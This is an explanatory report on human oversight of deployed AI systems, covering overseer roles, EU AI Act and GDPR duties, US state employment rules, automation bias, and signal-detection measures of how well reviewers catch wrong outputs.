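# Human oversight of AI outputs by system owners and end users: what it requires and how to test it

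## What human oversight of a deployed AI system is, and who does it

Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch its output while it is in use and step in when something goes wrong. Hospitals use AI systems to read scans, employers use them to score job interviews, and public authorities use them to sort benefit claims. Office workers also give whole tasks to AI agents, which take several steps in other software instead of only producing text. All of these systems make mistakes, and lawmakers, notably in the European Union, require human oversight where a mistake could do serious harm. Researchers have studied similar oversight for decades in aircraft, nuclear plants and factories that largely run themselves. Among other difficulties, they found that people's attention fades during long quiet periods and their skills decay without practice.

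*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed current account of human oversight. Twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law developed it after a seminar in 2025. They define oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns one or more people to monitor an AI system in a specific task and intervene when professional judgment, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act likewise defines risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm.

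Oversight must be deliberate, so a colleague who happens to notice a mistake is not an overseer. Its success is measured by the harm it prevents, which excludes a more common case, the reviewer who opens every file and signs every form but lets wrong outputs through. This measure is hard to apply because nobody observes the harm that would have happened without the overseer. In practice, a tester has to use a substitute, such as the share of wrong outputs that the overseer rejects or corrects (the catch rate).

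### The people involved

Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 AI recommendations a day, each to grant or refuse a benefit. Of these, 20 (2%) are wrong, and nothing on the screen marks them. Caseworkers review each recommendation before the office writes to the claimant.

The provider is the organisation that develops the system and supplies it under its own name. It knows the training data and test results and can change the model, but it does not see the caseworker at work and may never hear of a wrong refusal unless the office reports it. The office is the system owner, which the EU AI Act calls the "deployer". RTR's *Actors*, a guide from the Austrian regulator, describes the deployer as the party that decides whether and how to use a system and is responsible for that use. The owner can look across all 1,000 cases, and it can narrow the system's use, give caseworkers more time or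 switch the system off, but it usually cannot retrain the model.

A caseworker is an end user, someone who works with the system's outputs. She sees one claim at a time, with its documents, and can reject the recommendation without affecting the next claim. She is also an overseer, someone assigned to watch the system and intervene. In other workplaces, the overseer is a separate reviewer, either an expert in the subject or someone trained to monitor AI systems.

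The claimant, who is the affected person, knows the circumstances of the claim best but sees less of the system than anyone else involved. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), points out that affected people do not always know that software had a part in the decision. A claimant can ask for an explanation and contest the outcome, but only after the decision has been made.

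One person can hold several of these roles. Gaube and colleagues use the example of an automatic insulin pump. The manufacturer issues software updates, and the clinic adjusts the therapy settings. The patient, who is the end user, overseer and affected person, can override a suggested dose or turn the automation off.

Oversight roles are less clearly defined for general-purpose chatbots. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), much of the oversight of generative AI falls to users, because providers disclose that the system can make mistakes and recommend that people check important information. By the definition above, such a notice is not oversight on its own, because nobody has given the user time, training or a procedure for checking.

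### The task and the oversight of the task

Gaube and colleagues distinguish the task that people do with an AI system from the oversight of that task. In their example, the task is to find acute bleeding in a CT scan of the head. An AI tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, a radiologist or emergency doctor interprets the images, and the hospital supplies the clinical protocols and computer systems. Oversight aims to reduce the risk that this arrangement harms someone. It has its own staff, with a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift (a change in the system's inputs or performance after testing). It also has its own software for recording and flagging cases, and its own organisational needs, such as time set aside for review.

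A hospital that looks only at the task will conclude that it has oversight because a doctor reads every scan. The hospital also needs to ask who would notice if the doctors and the tool were making mistakes together.

The answer usually involves more than one group of people. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three levels of oversight, which in the head-scan example look like this:

| Level | Who | What they see | What they can change |
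|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist reporting the scan | One patient's images and notes, with the tool's flags and scores | This patient's report, the order of review, the call for a second opinion |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports over weeks or months | The scope of use, the interface, staff training, the model; they can also suspend the tool |
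| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, signs of use outside the approved purpose | The permission to use the tool, including orders to retrain or withdraw it |

Each level can miss what another would catch. When the tool misses one bleed, it looks like bad luck to the radiologist on duty, and only figures from many patients can show that the tool performs worse on a new scanner. But averages can hide a serious error in a small group of patients. A monthly review also comes too late for a patient the tool has already failed, so the EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight, when a person can still act before an output takes effect.

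When a system produces too many outputs to check individually, organisations review a sample afterwards. The EDPS warns that errors in the unsampled cases may go unnoticed. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) nevertheless predicts that delayed review will become more common, because it scales better as systems act more on their own.

### Monitoring, assessing, deciding, intervening

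Overseers at every level take the same four steps: they monitor the system, assess the risk in what they find, decide what to do and intervene. A radiologist notices that the tool has missed a bleed, judges that the miss endangers the patient, decides to override the tool and corrects its draft report. Systemic oversight is slower and involves more people. A safety officer sees a pattern of false alarms on a dashboard and assesses what it means for over- and undertreatment. A governance committee then limits the tool to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and informs the vendor.

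Gaube and colleagues model human oversight as a control loop, in which each intervention changes the task and therefore what the overseers see next. Overseers may also decide to do nothing or to pass the problem on. For example, a radiologist who cannot retrain the model can report a recurring error to the people who can.

Oversight fails at predictable points. Suppose the benefits system recommends refusing a claim because it has misread the claimant's income. The caseworker may miss the error because the interface did not show her the pay slip, because she did not look at it, or because she looked and drew the wrong conclusion. Gaube and colleagues call these failures of availability, detection and interpretation. They need different fixes, since training the caseworker won't help if the interface leaves out the pay slip. Intervention can also fail, because the caseworker may lack the authority,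 skill or time to correct the result.

A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is *on the loop* if the system runs by default and the person can stop or correct it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first position to a gate and the second to a switch.

Sources define oversight differently. The 2019 guidelines of an EU expert group, as summarised in the law-firm article *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle), treat both positions as models of oversight and add a third, *in command*, for general control over whether and how to use a system. Baum and Laux use a stricter definition, in which oversight is always a corrective role, so a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but does not provide oversight.

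The caseworkers in the benefits office are in the loop because no claim can proceed without them, and the office also expects them to catch the system's errors. Baum and Laux accept that one person may hold both roles, but they warn that someone who helps to run a process loses some of the distance needed to criticise it. Their main remedy is a second, independent overseer at the systemic or compliance level. Their strict vocabulary may not be worth insisting on, because a careful sign-off prevents as much harm as a careful veto, but they are right that a compulsory click shows only that someone was present.

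### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer must know enough about the situation (epistemic access), have the power to change the outcome (causal power), control their own actions (self-control), and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions).

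Knowledge covers the state of the system, the risks, the available interventions and their likely effects. The EDPS quotes an objection from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. An organisation installs a machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge concluded that a person can judge only whether the machine's decisions are acceptable in a general way. Sterz and colleagues require less knowledge than the objection assumes, since their overseer needs to know only enough to reduce the risk. For example, a caseworker who can see that a pay slip belongs to someone else does not need to apply the rules better than the software. But the objection holds where she has no independent way to tell a right output from a wrong one.

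Overseers must be able to use their power in practice. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a stop button that does not work, but organisations can also leave overseers powerless without any technical fault. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. According to the EDPS, advisers had formal authority to override the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads, little training and unclear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

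Sterz and colleagues define self-control as the ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion can undermine this, and so can the job itself. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails however conscientious the person is. The EDPS restates this condition as agency, the freedom to override when appropriate, which brings it closer to power. The original version is more useful to a system owner because it counts boredom and fatigue as defects in the design of the work.

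When overseers lack the right intentions, malice is only occasionally the cause. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but performance targets rewarded volume, and many processed them without proper review. The EDPS classes this as a failure of intentions, though the intentions came from management. Sterz and colleagues describe a milder conflict in hiring, where the same manager must find the best candidates and, as overseer, prevent unfairness. Accountability rules can also discourage intervention, since some people will stop overriding the system if every override requires a written report. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot keep out people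 with conflicting interests, but that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

Sterz and colleagues set no threshold for any of the four conditions, because what is enough for a music recommender would not be enough for a factory robot. They conclude that knowledge, power and self-control together make a person morally responsible for reducing a risk. A caseworker who lacks one of them is therefore not responsible in that sense, regardless of her job description. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations may use such overseers as scapegoats.

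### Three goals, each harder than the last

Gaube and colleagues order the goals of oversight by difficulty. The least demanding is *handover*, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The person needs enough awareness of the situation to take over safely, and the system has to signal that it has reached its limit. The EDPS cautions that many systems have no mechanism for doing so. In the benefits office, a handover would occur if the software passed a claim to a caseworker without a recommendation because the tax records contradicted the declared income.

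*Error detection* is harder because the system doesn't signal which recommendations are wrong. All 20 wrong ones look like the other 980, and a caseworker who accepts all 1,000 will be right 98% of the time. This is where automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, causes harm.

The most demanding goal is *synergy*, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone. This requires overseers to reject wrong outputs and leave right ones in place. Suppose the caseworkers catch 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations but also overturn about 20 (2%) of the 980 right ones. The office now makes 25 wrong decisions a day, 5 that the caseworkers missed and 20 that they introduced, whereas the system alone would have made 20. The additional errors do not necessarily mean more harm, because errors differ in severity. Claimants may still be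 better off if the 15 corrected errors were refusals to people with no other income and the 20 new ones were short delays.

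## What laws and standards require of owners and users

The EU AI Act sets out what the software's provider must build, what the benefits office must arrange, and what caseworkers must be able to do with a recommendation. European law does not specify how many of the software's errors the office must catch. Data protection law protects the claimant by restricting decisions that no person has really made. California and Colorado have recently adopted comparable rules for employers.

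The Act's main oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. These include safety components of products covered by the EU legislation in Annex I, and systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as education, credit scoring and public services. Software that recommends whether to grant a benefit falls under Annex III, but a chatbot that helps the same office draft emails normally does not. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports a European Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

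None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the start of the oversight article without changing its wording. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The benefits office therefore has about a year to prepare.

### What the provider must make possible

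The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text of 27 July 2026) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting.

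Providers can meet this duty by building a measure into the system, specifying one for the owner to carry out, or both. A built-in measure could be a screen that shows the claimant's pay slip beside the income figure the software extracted. A measure for the owner could be a second review of every refusal. The article also lists five things that overseers must be able to do.

People overseeing the system must be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect anomalies and unexpected performance. A caseworker needs to know, for example, that the system often misreads pay slips from people with two employers, but she does not need to know how the model calculates its result.

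They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. The article stresses this for systems that, like the benefits software, give people information or recommendations for a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they have serious doubts about how it will work.

The next requirement on the list is to interpret the output correctly. A score of 0.8 beside a claim could mean that 80% of similar claims were invalid, or only that this claim looks more suspicious than 80% of the others. If most claims are valid, even one in the most suspicious fifth may well be valid. A caseworker who mistakes the second meaning for the first will refuse people who are entitled to help, even if the software has worked as designed.

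Overseers must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The Act does not define these verbs, but they plausibly describe different actions. A caseworker could assess a claim without opening the recommendation, read the recommendation but disregard it, replace it with her own decision, or undo a refusal that has already taken effect. An office rule that forbade overrides for certain types of claim would conflict with this provision, because overseers must have the choice in every case.

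Finally, they must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it, with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state. In a safe state, the stopped system does no further harm and the work can continue by other means. For the benefits office, this means that somebody has to process the waiting claims once the software is off.

All five abilities are qualified by "as appropriate and proportionate", which gives the provider considerable discretion. The accompanying recital, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is firmer in adding that, where appropriate, the system should have built-in constraints it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. Recitals guide interpretation but create no duties of their own.

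The article sets a minimum number of human checkers only for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a camera feed against a list of wanted people. The owner may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Two officers who look at one screen together and agree would probably not count as having verified it separately. The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if two checks are considered disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border authorities are among the most obvious users of such systems, and a false match can lead to an arrest, so the exception could remove the second check where people need it most.

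### What the owner must arrange

The owner's central duty is in Article 26(2), which requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier).

Competence is different from training. A caseworker with twenty years' experience of benefit law is competent to judge a claim but may know nothing about the software's typical mistakes. Authority has to exist in practice as well as in the job description. In the Polish employment offices, managers discouraged advisers from using their authority to override the algorithm.

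Support is the vaguest of the four, and probably the most expensive. If five caseworkers share the 1,000 daily recommendations and each works for seven hours, they have about two minutes per claim. If that is too short to open the documents and check the income, training will not make the review adequate. The Act does not mention time, but the EDPS recommends that organisations give overseers enough time for review and stable, healthy and fair working conditions.

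*Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises the Act as giving design and information duties to providers and operational duties to deployers. Deployers must also monitor the system in use. An organisation that develops a system for itself has both sets of duties.

Article 4 originally required providers and deployers of any AI system, high-risk or not, to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI systems in an informed way. The Digital Omnibus amended this duty, so training guides from 2025 no longer describe current law. A general course on AI would not satisfy Article 26(2) in any case, because that provision concerns the particular people who oversee a particular system.

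The Act places no comparable duty on the caseworker herself, because she works under the authority of the office, which is the deployer. A person who uses a chatbot privately is not a deployer either, since the definition excludes personal, non-professional activity. The Act entitles overseers to certain conditions, but any obligations end users have come from their employer, their profession or other laws.

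Owners who want practical help before 2027 can use the guideline on human oversight from AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisor. AESIA last revised it on 10 December 2025, before the Omnibus amendment, and planned to update it afterwards.

### The draft European standard

Terms such as "effectively" and "proportionate" are too vague to give an engineer much guidance. The EU therefore relies on harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that complies with it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

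The standard for human oversight under Article 14, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. Oversight was originally going to be covered with logging and transparency in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), and guides from before the summer of 2026 still refer to that part. The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring.

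These forms of oversight differ in when a person checks the system. In the benefits office, retrospective review could mean that a senior caseworker examines fifty of last week's decisions. With alert-triggered intervention, the software would hold back a claim and call a caseworker when the tax records don't match the declared income. Continuous monitoring would require someone to watch the system throughout the day. A sample can miss an error, an alert can fail to go off, and the person watching can lose concentration.

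The draft includes retrospective review, so it takes a broader view of oversight than the EDPS, which concentrates on intervention before an output takes effect. This broader view is compatible with Article 14, which requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use. That period lasts for months or years, so it includes time after individual decisions have been made.

The choice of measure depends on time, which the draft covers in a clause on the *reaction timeframe*. Suppose the benefits office posts its letters at six in the evening. A caseworker who finds a wrong refusal at five can stop it. A reviewer who finds it the next morning can't stop the letter but may still correct the decision before the claimant misses a payment. If the error is found in a review at the end of the month, the office can only compensate for harm already done. An owner therefore needs to know how long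 each kind of error takes to cause harm before deciding who should review what, and when.

Another clause covers cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A clear candidate is software that disconnects part of an electricity grid within milliseconds, too fast for anyone to approve or veto each action. People can still limit in advance what the software may disconnect, and they can reverse its actions and review them afterwards. Providers may wrongly call intervention infeasible when it is only slow or expensive. For example, making a benefits decision wait a day for a caseworker is inconvenient but feasible.

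Several other clauses in the draft address problems that Article 14 leaves open. One covers overload and conflict, and another covers the review of oversight assignments. The draft has separate requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. For biometric identification, it covers the independence of the reviewers and technical means of preventing unreviewed identifications. Another clause covers testing for automation bias.

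The draft covers when a provider may leave a measure to the owner, how this is documented, and limits on residual risk, which is the risk that remains after other safeguards. Without these limits, a provider could respond to every known weakness by adding another check to the caseworker's list, because instructions cost less than a redesign.

The standard is more useful to providers than to owners. *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft from the British standards body BSI, describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The benefits office could still use it when buying software, for example by asking the supplier what reaction time it assumed and which measures it expects the office to carry out.

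DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. A draft at this stage gives no presumption of conformity. Its clauses may change, so owners should not write the current clause numbers into contracts.

ISO/IEC is also preparing an international document, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 42105, 2025). It covers the control and monitoring of AI systems for organisations of all types, which makes it more relevant to owners than the European draft. It reached the enquiry stage in November 2025, and ISO/IEC members in Germany could comment until 16 February 2026. Because it offers guidance instead of requirements, an owner could not use it to prove compliance with the AI Act.

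### Rules that start from the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives the benefits office a legal reason to take human review seriously. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The rule applies whether or not the software counts as AI.

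Whether the rule applies to a decision then depends on what counts as sufficient human involvement. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) defines an automated decision as one taken without *meaningful* human involvement, so a signature alone does not count as sufficient. The article links the provision to an €825 million fine against Uber.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, which banks used when deciding whether to grant loans. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment as looking at the whole process. If the score was decisive for the final outcome, the process included an automated decision, even if a bank employee had the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an owner can satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

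At the benefits office, a careful caseworker would accept nearly all the recommendations, because 98% of them are right. A high acceptance rate therefore would not settle whether caseworkers really make the decisions. It would be more revealing to know whether they opened the documents, how long they took and what happened when they disagreed. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that outsiders can hardly ever prove that a person really made a decision. The claimant is in a particularly weak position because she sees only the letter.

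Colorado places the burden of proof on the employer when software is used to assess job applicants. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) describes rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 for a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. If software ranks, scores, classifies or recommends an applicant, and the employer looks at the result before or during the decision, the rules presume that the result materially influenced the decision. The employer, who unlike the applicant can record how the review was done, can rebut the presumption with evidence of what else the reviewer considered, how much time they had and whether they had the authority to disagree.

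California's rule is simpler and easier to satisfy on paper. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate its output before anyone acts on it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) describes a 2018 letter about a dismissed warehouse worker, in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. After The Verge published the letter in 2019, Amazon denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the process. Those supervisors were on the loop, as the previous section uses the term, and California's rule would require them to be in the loop.

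That is a real change, because the dismissal can no longer go through by default. But SmarterArticles questions how much corroboration is worth if the supervisor checks the system's conclusion against the system's own figures. A supervisor who compares a low productivity rate with the log it was calculated from will find that they agree. To learn whether the scanner was broken or the worker was ill, she has to look elsewhere or speak to the worker.

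In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies that use high-impact AI to provide suitable human oversight, train the people who operate the systems and, where appropriate, give those affected access to human review and appeal. The first two duties concern staffing, as in the AI Act, and the third lets affected people challenge a decision, as in data protection law.

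The United Kingdom inherited the GDPR and has since loosened its limits on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines these as decisions with no meaningful human involvement. It permits more of them, subject to safeguards that include the right to human intervention and the right to contest the outcome.

In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that existing protections were not enough. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes its view that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The Committee thinks reviewers should be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that they also need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Independence is the harder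 condition to meet, since a reviewer who reads the system's recommendation first has already been exposed to it.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises powerful technology companies' freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less able to identify risks. It calls for an AI Bill and a new regulator. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government made no commitments by its deadline for responding, so the report's proposals remain recommendations.

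The main binding duties compare as follows:

| Who owes the duty | Rule | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Design the system so that people can understand, interpret, override and stop it, and can remain aware of automation bias | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| System owner | EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Assign overseers with competence, training, authority and support | The same dates |
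| Owner of a remote biometric identification system | EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | Act on a match only after two people have separately confirmed it, subject to exceptions | 2 December 2027 |
| Organisation that decides about a person using personal data | GDPR, Article 22 | Avoid solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies | Now |
| Employer in Colorado | Automated decision-making rules | Show that human review was real if it denies that a score influenced the decision | 1 January 2027 |
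| Employer in California | SB 947 | Have a person corroborate a system's output before discipline or dismissal that relies primarily on it | 1 July 2027 |

### Awareness of bias, and responsibility for it

Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection to the AI Act is that it mentions automation bias only among the provider's obligations, although the provider controls only some of the causes. Psychologists have linked the bias to interface design and the presentation of information, but also to tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the social environment. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the owner controls most of the rest. Laux and Ruschemeier trace the Act's focus on the provider to European product safety law, which concentrates on whoever makes the product.

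The wording is also a problem because it requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware" of the bias, and a provider could decide that a warning in the manual is enough. The caseworker would then know about automation bias but would still have only two minutes per claim. Conversely, an office that halved her workload might reduce the bias without making her more aware of it.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose to close this gap by interpretation. Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so in their view a provider has to find out whether its awareness measures work. They also argue that the training and support required by Article 26(2) should cover the causes of automation bias that an owner controls. This is a plausible reading of the two articles together, but no court has confirmed it, and an owner could object that the legislator named the bias in Article 14 but not in Article 26(2).

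Even under that reading, a regulator would struggle to prove a violation. A caseworker who accepts one wrong refusal may have trusted the software too much, misunderstood the law or made a mistake. Psychologists demonstrate automation bias across many decisions, usually in experiments, and recreating an office's work for a court would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what overseers were told about the bias and whether the time stamps on their decisions suggest inattention. Owners therefore have a practical reason to keep such records.

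People also sometimes disagree about whether an output was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a recruitment example in which a provider treats selection as fair if every group's success rate is at least 80% of the best group's. A system invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But a reviewer might reasonably see no unfairness, because the groups are so small that inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's threshold does not bind her, since EU non-discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. If she accepts the list, it is hard to tell whether she was biased towards the system or exercised judgment.

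Measures against automation bias can also go too far. A provider worried about liability could attach so many warnings that caseworkers reject correct recommendations, and the office and its claimants would bear the consequences. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may allow this by design, because it treats wrongly rejecting an output as less serious than wrongly accepting one. That may be defensible for a system that recommends refusals, but it is much less so for one that flags bleeding in the brain, where a patient could die if someone wrongly dismisses an alert.

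They also identify a gap in the Act's scope. Providers may assess for themselves that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk, for instance because it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Article 14 then does not apply to the system. The criteria for this exception do not include automation bias, although people can rely too much on a system that is only meant to support them.

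They propose that the harmonised standards require providers, and ideally owners, to follow current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. The draft standard partly meets this proposal, since its section on automation bias covers human factors more generally and covers testing as well as awareness. But it is written mainly for providers, so it does less to address workload and staffing.

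The Act's emphasis on providers has some merit. A provider can correct a misleading screen once for every customer, whereas a hundred benefits offices would each have to train their staff to compensate for it. The Joint Committee makes a similar point when it complains that British law lets developers pass their risks to deployers. The two criticisms are compatible because the provider should be responsible for the screen and the owner for the two minutes.

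### Whether people can do what the rules assume

Ben Green's 2022 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* reviews 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and raises a more fundamental objection. As Crick summarises it, many of these policies assume that people can perform functions that, according to the evidence, they cannot perform reliably. The policies may then do harm by offering false reassurance about flawed or controversial systems. For example, an authority that could never have introduced fully automated refusals may win approval for the same software by promising that a caseworker will check each refusal.

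Green therefore wants institutions to justify oversight before they adopt a system. They would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could review that justification. Suppose the benefits office ran a trial and its caseworkers caught only 4 of the 20 wrong recommendations. The office could not then present the caseworkers as the safeguard, but it could redesign the review, restrict the software to simple approvals, or decide not to use it.

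Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight and explicitly recognises that people rely too much on machines. It does not treat a person's mere presence as sufficient, and in that respect it is better than the policies Green criticises most strongly. But the Act does not expressly oblige the benefits office to measure, before it starts using the software, how many errors its own caseworkers catch. An office could appoint qualified people, train them and give them authority, and discover only later that they miss most of the mistakes.

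Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, accepts that research has shown oversight to be unreliable but thinks the debate is too narrowly focused on one person and one machine. She argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the people who shape an AI system and those it affects. A caseworker may notice more if she can ask a colleague about an odd recommendation or report it to someone who knows the software. This suggests that a trial should test the whole office, including its channels for questions and complaints, not just an individual at a screen.

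Another reply is that catching errors is only one reason to involve people. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof and colleagues point out that people in automated processes may be there to justify a decision, take responsibility for it or slow it down. Human involvement can also protect a claimant's dignity. Someone who loses the income she lives on has reason to want a person to listen to her, explain the decision and be able to change it, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers. The GDPR reflects this. Where it permits automated decisions on the basis of contract or consent, it gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result.

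This is a good argument for a human hearing, but a poor one for making caseworkers approve 1,000 recommendations a day. The claimant never meets the person who clicks "approve", and two minutes of routine checking do little for her dignity. She needs to know that software was involved, receive reasons she can dispute and reach someone who has time to reconsider the decision. An office that took the argument seriously might move some caseworkers from routine sign-off to appeals. If it also told the public that the remaining caseworkers were catching the software's mistakes, it would still need to provide the evidence Green demands.

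## How well people catch wrong AI outputs

To provide the evidence Green demands, the benefits office has to count how many wrong recommendations its caseworkers reject and how many correct ones they reject. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing such counts with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to describe how people pick out a signal from background noise. For an overseer, the signal is an error in the system's output.

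In signal detection theory, sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and response bias is how readily they report an error once something looks suspicious. A caseworker who misses half the errors may be unable to see them, in which case she needs better information, such as the pay slip on her screen. Or she may notice that something is odd and let it pass, in which case she may need more time, clearer instructions or a manager who accepts overrides.

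### Sensitivity and criterion

The calculation starts from the catch rate, H, and the false alarm rate, F, which is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to the checking of AI work:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%.

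Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how different correct and wrong outputs look to the overseer. When d′ is zero, she rejects both equally often, so her judgments are no better than guessing. The criterion, c, measures how much suspicion she needs before she rejects an output. When c is zero, the share of wrong outputs she accepts equals the share of correct ones she rejects. She leans towards accepting when c is positive and towards rejecting when it is negative.

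Suppose the caseworkers catch 60% of the wrong recommendations and reject 5% of the correct ones. Then z(H) is about 0.25 and z(F) about −1.64, which makes d′ about 1.9 and c about 0.7. The caseworkers distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones fairly well, and they lean towards accepting.

The catch rate alone is misleading, because a caseworker who rejected every recommendation would score 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors in a test, so that people who reject everything lose points. Small tests also need a correction, because if someone catches all five errors, the catch rate (H) is 100% and its z-score is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a catch and one error to the counts, which gives 5.5 out of 6, or 92%.

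Langer and colleagues apply the same approach to unfair outputs, which requires choosing a standard of fairness before counting those that overseers caught.

### When review reduces errors

At these rates, the caseworkers catch 12 of the day's 20 wrong recommendations and miss 8. They also overturn 49 of the 980 correct ones. The office therefore makes 57 wrong decisions that day, while the software alone would have made 20. Only about one in five of the 61 recommendations the caseworkers rejected was wrong.

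The general condition is easy to derive. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong and N the number of outputs. Without review there are pN errors. Review removes HpN of them and adds F(1 − p)N new ones, so it reduces the total only if Hp is greater than F(1 − p), or

H/F > (1 − p)/p

At the benefits office, p is 2%, so the catch rate has to be more than 49 times the false alarm rate. The caseworkers' ratio is 12. The requirement becomes much stricter as errors become rarer:

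| Share of outputs that are wrong | H/F must exceed | Highest false alarm rate at which review breaks even, if reviewers catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.06% |

An update that makes the software more accurate can therefore turn a useful review into a harmful one, even if the caseworkers work exactly as before.

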